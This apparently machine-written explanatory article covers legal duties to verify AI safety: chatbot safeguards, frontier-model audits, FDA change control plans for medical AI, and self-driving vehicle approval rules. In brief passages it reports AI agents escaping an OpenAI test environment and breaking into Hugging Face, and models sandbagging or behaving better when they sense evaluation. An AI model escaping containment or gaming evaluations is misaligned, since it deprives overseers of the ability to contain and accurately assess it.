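# Legal requirements to verify AI safety before and after deployment

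## What a legal duty to verify AI safety consists of

A legal duty to verify AI safety requires a company that develops or uses an AI system to show, with evidence someone else can examine, that the system or the company meets a stated safety requirement. Makers of medicines and aircraft have had such duties for decades. Legislators have since written comparable rules for medical software that uses AI, self-driving vehicles, and systems that the European Union classes as high-risk, such as those that sort job applicants. California, New York and Illinois have also written rules for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, known as "frontier models", which underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

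Methods for checking AI safety have developed more slowly than the institutions that oversee it. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a study with mostly Chinese contributors, assessed 24 countries from public information and found most of them weaker on technical evaluation, verification and accountability than on organisation. Fewer than 30% of the countries had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) judge in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI systems receive less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. They use "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true and "evaluation" for measuring the properties of a system or company, and an audit can involve both.

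### Four duties

Laws in this field combine four duties: to build a safeguard into the system, to produce evidence that it works, to keep checking it after release, and to give an outsider access.

Suppose a law requires a public chatbot to refuse help with suicide or with making poisons. The developer places a classifier between the user and the model. This small program scores each message for danger, and the system blocks any message that scores above a threshold. Installing the classifier fulfils the duty to build in a safeguard, but nobody yet knows how many dangerous messages get through. Evidence might come from running several thousand dangerous and harmless test messages through the classifier and recording the share of each kind that is blocked. The requirement can be tested only if someone settles which requests count as dangerous and what failure rate is tolerable. Brundage and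 colleagues found that developers' own safety claims were often too vague for an outsider to verify.

Once the chatbot is in public use, the duty to keep checking means reading logs and complaints to find conversations that the filter missed. The duty to give access means letting someone outside the company send test messages, inspect the threshold or read those logs, so that everyone else doesn't have to depend on the developer's account.

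California's laws on companion chatbots, which people use for social conversation, impose some of these duties more fully than others. Under SB 243, enacted in 2025, a companion chatbot may not engage with users unless its operator maintains a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text*. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) adds that the protocol must include referring users at risk to a crisis service, and that operators must publish its details. From July 2027, operators must also tell the state each year how many referrals they issued. That number doesn't include conversations in which a referral should have been issued but wasn't.

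When the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed the bill in July 2025, the text still required regular third-party audits and a published summary of their findings. Legislators removed the audit requirement before enactment but returned to the idea a year later in SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, describes the safeguards built into SB 1119: time limits for minors, mental health resources, and alerts to parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, a summary on a bill-tracking site, also lists a yearly risk assessment and an independent audit. The audit reports are confidential, but the attorney general will publish an annual report on them from 2028.

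### From training to withdrawal

An AI system passes through training, testing, internal use, release, operation, modification and withdrawal, though seldom strictly in that order, since a developer may retrain a model while the public is using it. During training, a checker can examine the data, such as the sample messages the filter learns from. Testing measures how the filter performs on messages that were not in its training data. During internal use, the developer's staff work with the model, sometimes through tools that have broader permissions than the public product. At release, the developer settles the configuration that customers receive. During operation, some users phrase requests in ways no tester tried. Withdrawal ends the service, but a copy of the model may remain in a customer's data centre or with a thief, who can run it without the filter.

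A duty that begins at release does not cover what goes wrong earlier. In July 2026, AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, escaped a test environment at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in did not trigger a mandatory report under SB 53, California's law on frontier models, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026). The paper attributes this to the law's narrow definition of a reportable incident, which centres on death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

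A check can also become out of date even if nobody has changed the safeguard. Suppose the filter passes its tests in March, and in April the developer connects the chatbot to a web search tool. The filter reads only what the user types, so it would miss dangerous instructions in a retrieved page. Brundage and colleagues call such changes "configuration drift". Their other examples include a relaxed threshold, a different classifier, and new routing rules that send some users' messages to another model. People may also learn which wordings get past the filter, or a new group may start using the product.

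An audit finding may therefore become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues propose certificates that name the model version and safety configuration they cover and expire automatically after a material change. They also propose reviewing a company's governance once or twice a year and again after every major training run, release or incident, with automated monitoring for the fastest-changing settings. At the end of 2025, by contrast, outside assessments were one-off, and companies frequently updated their systems without inviting the assessors back. There is also no consensus on how large a change should require a new certificate. Medical regulators and the EU have each had to answer that question in law.

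### Who checks, and what each can see

The developer has the most access to the system. Its staff can read the training data, the filter's threshold and the logs, and can test as much as their budget allows. But they work for a company that gains from releasing on time, and Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early. An internal audit function, a unit with some independence from the product teams, may reduce this conflict of interest, but Brundage and colleagues do not consider internal auditors independent enough to give outsiders credible assurance. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) recommends that checkers see the most sensitive technical material only in a controlled environment, for a limited time and under monitoring.

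An auditor hired by the developer sees only what the contract allows. Most outside evaluators have "black-box" access, meaning they send messages and read replies as a customer would. "Grey-box" access adds some internal information, and "white-box" access lets evaluators inspect the model's internal values. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that, as of January 2026, outside evaluators had not tried white-box access on any closed model, meaning one whose developer keeps those values private.

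The contract can also govern what the public learns. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the talks who said Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators may publish. A month earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". The companies' worry about trade secrets has some basis, because the facts that reveal a model's risk can overlap with those a competitor would want.

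A regulator, an insurer or an industry-funded pool could choose and pay the auditor instead. This would prevent the developer from picking a lenient one, but the auditor would have no more access than before unless the law also expanded it. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence on how well these arrangements work.

The state can compel access where a statute allows it, and it holds national security information that private auditors lack. Its main weakness is staffing. The UK AI Security Institute reports more than 100 technical staff, and its American counterpart has far fewer resources. Brundage and colleagues conclude that private auditors should do most of the work under public supervision. Several of them belong to organisations that might receive that work, such as METR and Apollo Research, so their preference deserves some caution. Their point that governments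 find it hard to recruit specialists is valid regardless of that interest.

Their paper ranks audits by how much the auditor must take on trust.

| Assurance level | Duration | What the auditor sees | What the audit can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access, with filters on or off; some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Gaps between documents and practice; any concealment |
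| 2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access; sample logs; incident records; staff interviews | Sloppy practice; selective reporting of test results | Problems in areas outside the sample; hidden training runs |
| 3, high | Several years | White-box access; continuous monitoring; any internal process | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; hardware; unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Evasion methods unknown to the designers |

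In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that only the limited level could be achieved immediately. They expected the moderate level to become achievable within months and thought the two highest levels were not yet feasible. Working on site does not by itself determine an audit's level. According to Goyal and colleagues, in the only outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed beforehand. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

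How much access an auditor needs depends on what the auditor wants to know. Goyal and colleagues simulated audits by training small neural networks to act as the auditor, varying their access to the audited model's internals, the number of queries, and the size of the auditing network. More queries and a larger network helped more than deeper access when the task was to estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people. Access to the internals was decisive when the task was to detect a developer who passes off a model's answer to one input as its answer to another. Both experiments used small models built for the purpose, so the exact trade-offs may not carry over to a frontier model. By analogy, though, an outsider who wants to estimate the chatbot filter's failure rate mainly needs permission to send many messages, while one who suspects the developer of running test messages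 through a stricter filter than the public gets needs access to the system's internals.

### Documents, procedures and performance

Laws often leave unclear whether a checker must find, for example, that a company has a filter policy, that it tested the filter before release as the policy requires, or that the filter blocks 98 of every 100 dangerous requests. A checker can confirm in an afternoon that the policy exists. Confirming that staff follow it requires records and interviews. Measuring how well the filter works requires testing the system itself, in the configuration that the public uses.

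*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) similarly distinguishes "controls", which are documents, governance and organisational safeguards, from "testing", which measures behaviour under specified conditions. It translates the Act's requirements into concrete checks and sorts them by whether they examine the data, the model, company processes or the finished product. Most of its checks for technical robustness are tests, such as feeding the system extreme inputs or deliberately attacking it. All seven of its checks for human oversight are controls, so a checker following the list would confirm that an operator can override the system, but would not necessarily measure how often real operators notice an error in time.

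SB 1119 raises the same difficulty. In the June 2026 version that CalMatters summarises, the auditor reports whether the operator has "established and adhered to" policies that comply with the bill, and the lead auditor certifies the result under penalty of perjury. The penalty gives the auditor a strong reason to be truthful about documents and procedures, but a company could still adhere to a policy that lets dangerous conversations through.

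Performance tests are also limited, because they cover only the conditions the tester chose, on the day of the test, and give little evidence of whether the company will repeat them after the next update. Buscemi and colleagues therefore treat controls and testing as complements.

### Systems without a fixed function

A car's emergency brake has a single function, so engineers can list the speeds, road surfaces and obstacles it must handle and measure whether it stops the car in time. No list of test messages comes close to covering what users might send a general-purpose model, because it accepts any text, and a user can put the same dangerous request in another language, inside a story, or in harmless-looking pieces sent from several accounts.

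A failed attempt to draw out a dangerous answer is also ambiguous, because the model may lack the ability or the tester may have lacked the skill. In their sample conclusion for a limited audit, Brundage and colleagues therefore claim only that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. Some models also respond to signs that they are being tested. They may behave better than they would in use, or perform below their true ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Goyal and colleagues cite models' awareness of evaluation as one reason to check whether audit evidence is faithful. A developer can also spoil a test unintentionally if the questions end up in the training data.

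A duty to verify safety must also specify what to test. A model that refuses a harmful request in a single chat may assist with the same project when other software breaks it into steps and gives the model tools, while a model with worrying abilities may be safe enough behind strong controls. Testing components separately cannot establish whether either system is safe. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned, describes a "lack of rigorous science of AI evaluation". It favours a "trust but verify" policy that supplements developers' disclosures with third-party evaluation and the reporting of harms after release. It supports reporting on the grounds that even perfectly designed safety policies will not prevent every serious harm.

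### Five questions for any such law

Five questions make it possible to compare laws as different as a medical device rule and a frontier model statute: what the developer must build in, at which stage the duty applies, who checks, what proof the check relies on, and whether the checking has worked.

SB 243 requires the operator to have a protocol against suicide and self-harm content in place before the chatbot engages with anyone. The law as enacted assigns no outside auditor. Instead, the operator must publish the protocol and, from July 2027, report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. The proof consists of a description of the safeguard and a count of referrals. It is not yet known whether this checking works, because the first reports are not yet due and a count of referrals will not include the people the chatbot failed to refer.

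## Medical AI: approving future changes in advance

Makers of AI medical devices have been required to prove safety before sale for longer than makers of any other AI product. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) reports that 78% of the 1,357 devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) are in radiology. Each device has a stated intended use, such as finding signs of a stroke on a brain scan, so a reviewer knows what to test.

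A manufacturer can bring a medical device to the US market by three main routes. Under the "510(k)" route, it shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, called the predicate. The "De Novo" route is for lower-risk devices that have no predicate, so the manufacturer must show directly that the device is safe and effective. Premarket approval, the strictest route, is for the highest-risk devices. Nearly all AI devices have used 510(k), which does not require prospective testing on people, according to Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*.

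All three routes were designed for products that seldom change. A maker must apply again before any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Retraining an AI model changes its internal numerical values, so the same X-ray may get a different answer afterwards, and nobody can tell by reading the code which answers will change. Every round of retraining could therefore require a new application. But a model that isn't retrained can become less accurate as hospitals buy new scanners and start treating different patients, a problem known as drift.

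### The change control plan

The FDA outlined a solution in a 2019 discussion paper, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022. The maker submits a "predetermined change control plan" with its application that describes future changes and how the maker will test them. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again.

Section 360e-4 of the U.S. Code requires the device to be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a maker cannot get a weak product approved by promising to improve it. A device on the 510(k) route must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. The FDA may require performance standards for the changes, labelling that keeps users informed, and notification if the device does not work as intended under the plan.

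The statute also prevents unreviewed changes from becoming the standard for other products. A company that uses the device as a predicate must compare its own product with the version the FDA reviewed, without any changes later made under the plan. Otherwise, a new product might only have to match a device that had been retrained ten times since the FDA examined it.

The current guidance is the August 2025 version of the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). It calls for a description of the planned changes, a method for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. The December 2024 version has the same structure and describes each part in detail.

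The description of modifications lists each change and the reason for it. The FDA recommends keeping the list to a few specific, testable changes. These may include better accuracy from retraining on the same kind of data, compatibility with more scanners, or better performance for a subgroup of the approved patients. The maker should also state how often it expects to update the device, whether updates will be automatic, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The FDA will consider automatic updates but suggests that makers set limits on them.

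The modification protocol describes how the maker will carry out and test each change. It covers how the maker will collect new data and the method for establishing the correct answer in each case, which the FDA calls the reference standard. Developers should not have access to the test data while they build the model, and most of the test data should come from different sites than the training data. The protocol also specifies what will trigger retraining, which statistical tests and pass marks the new version must meet, and how the update will reach users.

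The impact assessment compares the original device with versions that each include one change, then considers all the changes together. It covers benefits, risks and unintended bias. Changes that are harmless separately can interact. For example, retraining for higher sensitivity may produce more false alarms, and supporting a new scanner with noisier images may add to them.

In February 2026, the international standard ISO 13485 replaced most of the FDA's own requirements for manufacturers' quality systems, which govern how a company documents and approves changes. Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* reports that by that September, an international forum of device regulators had issued guidance on change control plans for software, intended to harmonise national rules.

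### Example: retraining an X-ray reader every six months

Suppose a company sells software that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves suspicious images up the radiologist's queue. The FDA describes a similar hypothetical device but gives no numbers, so assume the original version detects 90% of misplaced tubes (its sensitivity) and leaves 85% of well-placed tubes unflagged (its specificity). The company wants to retrain the software every six months on new X-rays and make it compatible with more X-ray machines over time.

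The first pass mark might require the lower limit of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity to be above 90%, so that a lucky result on a small sample doesn't count as an improvement. If the test set contains 400 misplaced tubes and the new version finds 376 of them, its sensitivity is 94% and the lower limit is about 91%, so it passes. Finding 94 out of 100 gives the same sensitivity, but the lower limit falls below 90% and the update fails. The company therefore needs enough misplaced tubes for each test, which could be difficult every six months if they are rare.

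A second pass mark would protect specificity, because a model can detect more misplaced tubes by flagging more images. If the plan allowed a loss of two percentage points and the company compared each version only with the one before it, specificity could fall from 85% to 75% over five updates, and every update would pass. The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the one before it, which would prevent that gradual decline. The plan could also set separate pass marks for each make of X-ray machine and for groups of patients at higher risk.

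Reusing test images is also a problem because developers gradually learn which ones the model gets wrong. If the company runs the same 400 cases every six months, later scores may overstate how well the model works on new patients. The FDA asks makers how they will prevent this. The simplest way is to collect new test images for each round, though this adds to the cost.

If the new version misses a pass mark, the company must record the failure and keep the existing version in use. It may repeat the test only if it traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan. The FDA's scenarios for this and other devices suggest how it would treat various changes:

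| Change the company wants to make | Covered by the plan? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain on new X-rays from the approved patient population | Yes, if it meets every pass mark | The plan specifies the change and the test |
| Support another X-ray machine | Yes, if the plan includes it and performance is statistically equivalent | The plan specifies the new input |
| Also detect a collapsed lung | No | This is a new function, even if it is just as accurate |
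| Establish the correct answers by a different method | No | The plan includes the retraining, but the company did not follow the authorised test |
| Use the software on patients outside the approved population | No | The FDA has not reviewed this use |
| Send results directly to patients | No | The plan did not assess the risks of use without a clinician |

The last four changes would need a new application. EU law draws a comparable line with its concept of "substantial modification".

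The FDA, or for some devices an outside body it has accredited, reviews the evidence before sale. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 903 AI devices, of which 437 were eligible for outside review. After authorisation, the company tests its own updates. It must keep the evidence that it would otherwise have submitted, but the FDA does not intend to re-examine updates that followed the plan, even when the company later applies for another change. If the company departs from the plan, the device generally becomes illegal to sell, and the FDA can seize it or seek an injunction. The FDA therefore relies on the company to run the test it approved in advance properly and to report the result honestly.

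### Recalls and clinical testing

Recalls give some indication of how well premarket review works. Lee and colleagues checked 950 FDA-cleared AI devices against the agency's recall database in November 2024 and found 182 recalls involving 60 devices (6.3%). Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the recalls. About 43% of recalls came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate for all 510(k) devices. Faults that appear so early were probably present when the FDA cleared the device, and a better premarket test might have found some of them.

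Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Lee and colleagues counted both prospective trials and tests on existing patient data as validation, and adjusted for the type of manufacturer, clearance period and medical specialty. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of recall. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch early. Another possible explanation is that these companies sell more units, so more users could notice a fault.

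Ren and colleagues found a weaker link with clinical testing. Their sample included 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024, of which 43 had been recalled, at a median of 458 days after authorisation. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% for devices with one. Much of this difference disappeared when they accounted for other characteristics. For a typical radiology device that combined software and hardware and had no reported safety problems, they estimated a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a study and 3.7% with one. The uncertainty intervals were wide and largely overlapped.

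Hardware may explain part of the disagreement. In Ren and colleagues' sample, 12.1% of products that combined software with a physical device had a recall, compared with 2.1% of standalone software. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for this difference. If makers of combined products also report less clinical testing, some of the apparent effect of missing validation may come from hardware faults. The two studies give moderate support for requiring more clinical testing but don't show how many recalls it would prevent.

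Ren and colleagues counted 505 devices, or 56% of their sample, with a reported clinical performance study. Such a study can show that software identifies a disease accurately without showing that patients benefit. According to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, only three of the cleared devices had been tested on patient outcomes.

Neither recall study measured drift. A device can lose accuracy for years without a recall if nobody compares its answers with later diagnoses. Lee and colleagues also excluded software updates that makers had not labelled as recalls, so their count may miss faults that companies fixed in routine updates.

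### Monitoring after approval

A common objection to approving changes in advance is that the FDA asks for too little monitoring afterwards. In its December 2024 guidance, the FDA "anticipates" that makers will track safety and performance as they update a device, and says that their procedures "may include" monitoring in real use. In an appendix, the FDA asks whether the maker has a plan to monitor performance and, if not, why it considers one unnecessary. It also asks how the maker will track misdiagnoses that don't count as adverse events, notice falling accuracy in particular groups of patients, and restore an earlier version if an update goes wrong. These questions cover the main risks, but the FDA offers them as examples and does not expect every maker to answer all of them.

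Reports from users are a poor substitute for planned monitoring. Ren and colleagues searched the FDA's database of adverse events and the safety notices published by regulators in 18 European countries. They found no matching report in either source for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. They may have missed some reports because they searched by manufacturer and device name. But a radiologist who notices that the software has missed a tube can correct the reading, and may see no reason to report the error.

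The FDA can answer that it has the legal power to include notification and performance requirements in a plan, and that makers must already follow its quality-system rules. It is also preparing further guidance. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that one of the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027 is to finalise its January 2025 draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life cycle.

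Industry groups warn against excessive requirements. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers, argues that a poorly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. It also wants the FDA to consider whether its rules are practical in busy clinics. The concern about delay applies more to premarket trials than to monitoring, which takes place while patients are already benefiting from the device. Monitoring still requires someone to collect later diagnoses and compare them with the software's answers. Lee and colleagues suggest a compromise that would let a device reach patients early but end its clearance unless the maker later provides confirming data.

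### General-purpose models

A change control plan depends on a fixed intended use, a reference standard for correct answers, and a short list of expected changes. A general-purpose model usually has none of these. It may summarise a patient's notes, suggest a diagnosis and answer questions about a drug, and retraining it for one task may change how it performs on the others. The FDA treats even one additional function strictly, as the collapsed-lung example shows.

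The FDA has begun to consider generative AI, which produces text or images in response to a request. In September 2026, MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reported that no medical device on the market used it in a regulated way. The month before, the FDA (2026) had said in a discussion paper that devices that use generative AI may pose "unique risks" compared with other medical software. The paper includes 26 questions, and Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that it is not guidance. The agency plans to draft guidance in fiscal 2027.

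The FDA proposes to base its requirements on how independently a device acts and how clinically significant its output is, according to the law firm Katten. The maker would first test the device's competence on benchmarks and then confirm it in clinical use. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that the approach is partly modelled on how doctors qualify. It would allow the FDA to assess a broader range of tasks than a single accuracy test can cover. But the comparison with doctors has limits, because a model that passes a difficult exam may still get simple cases wrong that any qualified doctor would get right.

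Many makers of generative AI devices will build on a model from another company. If the supplier updates that model, the device may change even though its maker has retrained nothing, and the maker can't plan tests for a change it doesn't know about. The FDA's paper therefore raises the possibility of monitoring the underlying model as well as the device. It also discusses a "master file", through which the model's developer could give the FDA information to use when reviewing devices. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), such a file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each device maker would still have to show that its device is safe and effective. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments on the proposals, with conflicting advice.

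The method could transfer more easily to individual safeguards than to whole models. A chatbot filter, for example, has one task, and experts can label test messages as dangerous or harmless. Its developer could agree on pass marks with a regulator in advance, retrain the filter every month, and release only the versions that pass. But the test messages would become outdated faster than X-rays do, as users learn new ways past the filter. The plan would have to require new attack attempts in each round, preferably from testers who did not help train the filter.

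## Self-driving vehicles: proof before approval and monitoring on the road

A self-driving car has to cope with whatever happens on the street, whereas an X-ray reader answers a single question that experts can mark right or wrong. Regulators therefore first ask the manufacturer to state where and when the car will drive. These limits, which engineers call the operational design domain, include road types, speeds, weather, light and geographic area. An automated driving system is the hardware and software that together do all the driving within those limits.

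### The UN rules adopted in 2026

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body in Geneva, adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. It put the same technical requirements into two texts because countries belong to two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose parties include the EU, Japan and the United Kingdom, and a vehicle approved in one of these countries can be sold in the others without further checks. The second text falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, China and Canada. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes it as a non-binding template that each country can choose whether to turn into law. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, more than half of the 62 parties to the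 1958 agreement voted, all in favour of the regulation.

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties on 30 July that the regulation will count as adopted after six months unless more than one-fifth of them object, which means at least 13 of the 62. The regulation should take effect at the end of January 2027. It covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, but does not apply to driver assistance systems, which require the driver to keep watching the road.

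The EU adopted its own rules without waiting for the UN. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) lets authorities approve fully automated vehicles for a predefined area, a fixed route between two hubs, or automated parking.

### What a manufacturer must prove

The UN rules contain few numbers. They require, for example, that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision" (ADS means automated driving system). The draft set no quantitative performance requirements, according to the law firm Sidley's analysis, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Japan's co-chair of the drafting group explained in March 2026 that the rules rely less on pass/fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management system, its safety case, and its reports from vehicles in service, according to *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a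 page on the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs.

A safety management system is the set of procedures a company uses to control risk from the first design to the last vehicle on the road. It specifies who may make safety decisions, how the company trains them and how it follows up on hazards. Internal and external auditors review the system periodically. The safety case is the company's structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The approval authority reviews this argument.

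Suppose a company wants approval for a driverless taxi on city streets with speed limits up to 50 km/h, in rain but not in snow. It must first describe how it finds the situations to test. The regulation distinguishes normal driving, such as stopping at a pedestrian crossing, from critical situations, such as a child running out from behind a van, and from failures, such as a camera that stops working in the middle of a junction. Each situation has many versions. Testing ten values each for the child's speed, the taxi's speed, the width of the gap and the light would require 10,000 versions of one scene.

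The company can run all of these in simulation but only a few on a test track, where it can use a dummy in place of the child. It can also use the track results to check whether the simulation is reliable. If the simulated taxi stops two metres short of the dummy and the real one stops half a metre short, the other simulated results are also in doubt. Driving on public roads exposes the taxi to situations that nobody thought of. The authority examines the test environments and the evidence from them, and may demand a demonstration or further tests.

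Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the regulation's provisions on how much testing is enough. The safety case must state the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage" (ODD is the operational design domain). Assessors judge whether simulation, track and road tests together cover the foreseeable conditions, including those at the edge of the domain. Foretellix concludes that miles driven are not evidence by themselves. It sells software for measuring coverage, so it benefits from a strict reading, but the quoted passages support the point that a large number of tests is not sufficient.

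The manufacturer proposes the metrics and targets, and the authority decides whether they are reasonable. Two authorities could reach different conclusions from the same evidence. Because the parties to the 1958 agreement recognise each other's approvals, a company might apply to the more lenient authority.

The standard for the whole argument is also open to interpretation. The system must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", and draft guidance on GlobalAutoRegs leaves the manufacturer to explain how it determines that level. The manufacturer may compare the system with data on a population of drivers or with a description of good driving behaviour, and the guidance gives neither priority. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) discusses one way to quantify competence, in which expert assessors ride with human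 drivers and record their opinion of the driving. The method would have to be expanded considerably to provide criteria for every kind of scenario and for the driving cultures of different European countries.

Officials are still working out how to apply the text. In September 2026, the UK listed requirements in Regulation 185 that have no matching assessment provision, and assessment provisions that have no matching requirement, according to a list of working papers on GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Without an assessment provision, a manufacturer could have to meet a requirement that assessors have no instructions to check.

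### The data recorder

The rules require a built-in recorder like an aircraft's black box. Ordinary cars already have crash recorders, but these typically save data only in crashes severe enough to set off the airbags, so they may record nothing when a car hits a cyclist. Chen and Hynd (2025), in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, advised the British government on what the new recorder should store. The recorder logs time-stamped entries showing whether the system or a person was driving, whether the system asked a person to take over, when it began an emergency manoeuvre, and whether it detected a collision or a serious fault.

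Certain events also trigger a more detailed recording. An April 2026 correction to the draft, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), made camera images mandatory from seven seconds before the event to seven seconds after. Investigators can then compare what the car did with what the safety case predicted. In Britain, the entry that shows who was driving would also help decide whether the company or the person in the car is liable.

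An authority can test the recorder fairly directly by staging a collision with a dummy, reading out the data and checking whether the entries match what happened. The draft guidance calls for an electronic interface that follows a publicly available standard, so an investigator does not need the manufacturer's own equipment. The manufacturer must still supply the information needed to interpret the data.

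### The automatic safe stop

The second built-in safeguard brings the vehicle to a safe state when the system can no longer drive. The UN rules call this state a "mitigated risk condition". The EU's 2022 regulation uses "minimal risk condition" and defines it as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The vehicle may start this manoeuvre because of a fault, a collision or approaching conditions outside the operating domain, such as snow in the taxi example.

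AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains that a self-driving system's duties depend on whether it relies on a person in the car to take over when asked. If it does, it must check that this person is ready before it hands over control, and it must stop the car safely if nobody responds. A system that has no such person must always be able to stop the car safely on its own.

An authority can test the stop by disconnecting a sensor on a track or having the person in the driver's seat ignore the request to take over. Regulation 185 requires the manufacturer's own tests to include situations in which the system must start this manoeuvre. It is easy to observe whether the car stops, but whether it chose a safe place and moment depends on the surrounding traffic. A car that stops in a fast lane meets a simple requirement to stop but creates a new hazard. In September 2026 the UK was still asking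 how to define the safe state, how to assess its risks, and what the system must record and report afterwards.

### The United States, California and Great Britain

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting the federal safety standards, and no authority approves a vehicle before sale. The standards cover matters such as brakes and windscreen wipers, but not yet how well an automated system drives. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began work on a standard for this in March 2026, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). By law, the standard must be objective, with tests that manufacturers can run themselves, so it would be quite unlike the UN approach. The United States voted for the UN text, but Sidley considers it almost certain that the country will not adopt it into domestic law.

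A company whose vehicle does not meet an existing standard, for instance because it has no manual controls, can ask NHTSA for an exemption. The agency now attaches operating conditions to exemptions and can change them as the system develops, so a company may start with a small, low-speed service and later ask to expand. The FDA, by contrast, has a method for approving changes to medical software in advance.

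For most other vehicles, federal checking begins after something has gone wrong. Since 2021, companies have had to report certain crashes to NHTSA within a set time. Before that, the agency often learned of them from the press or the police. Between June and the end of 2025, it received reports of 517 crashes involving automated driving systems. By July 2026, its follow-up of reports on automated driving and driver assistance systems had contributed to seven investigations and prompted seven recalls. The crash count is a poor measure of safety without the number of miles the vehicles drove. It also cannot be compared with earlier years, because NHTSA stopped requiring reports of some types of crash in 2025.

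Unlike federal law, California requires companies to get permission before they test or deploy self-driving vehicles. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial deployment, and it can suspend these permits. The Public Utilities Commission separately decides whether a company may carry passengers. Since July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law.

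Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The government will authorise each vehicle together with an "authorised self-driving entity", the company responsible for how it drives. Most of the Act depends on detailed rules that ministers are still preparing. In 2025 the government announced pilot passenger services for spring 2026 and aimed to have the whole system running in the second half of 2027.

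| Regime | Who decides before public use | Main proof | Checks after release | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | National approval authority | Audited safety management, safety case, tests | Monitoring and reports by the manufacturer | Due in force at the end of January 2027 |
| US federal law | The manufacturer | Its own certification against general vehicle standards | Crash reports, investigations, recalls | In force; standard for automated driving in preparation |
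| California | Two state agencies | Permit applications for each stage | Suspension of permits, police notices | In force |
| Great Britain | The government | Evidence of careful and competent driving | Continuing duties on the authorised company | Act passed; detailed rules incomplete |

### Cruise: a safe stop that caused harm

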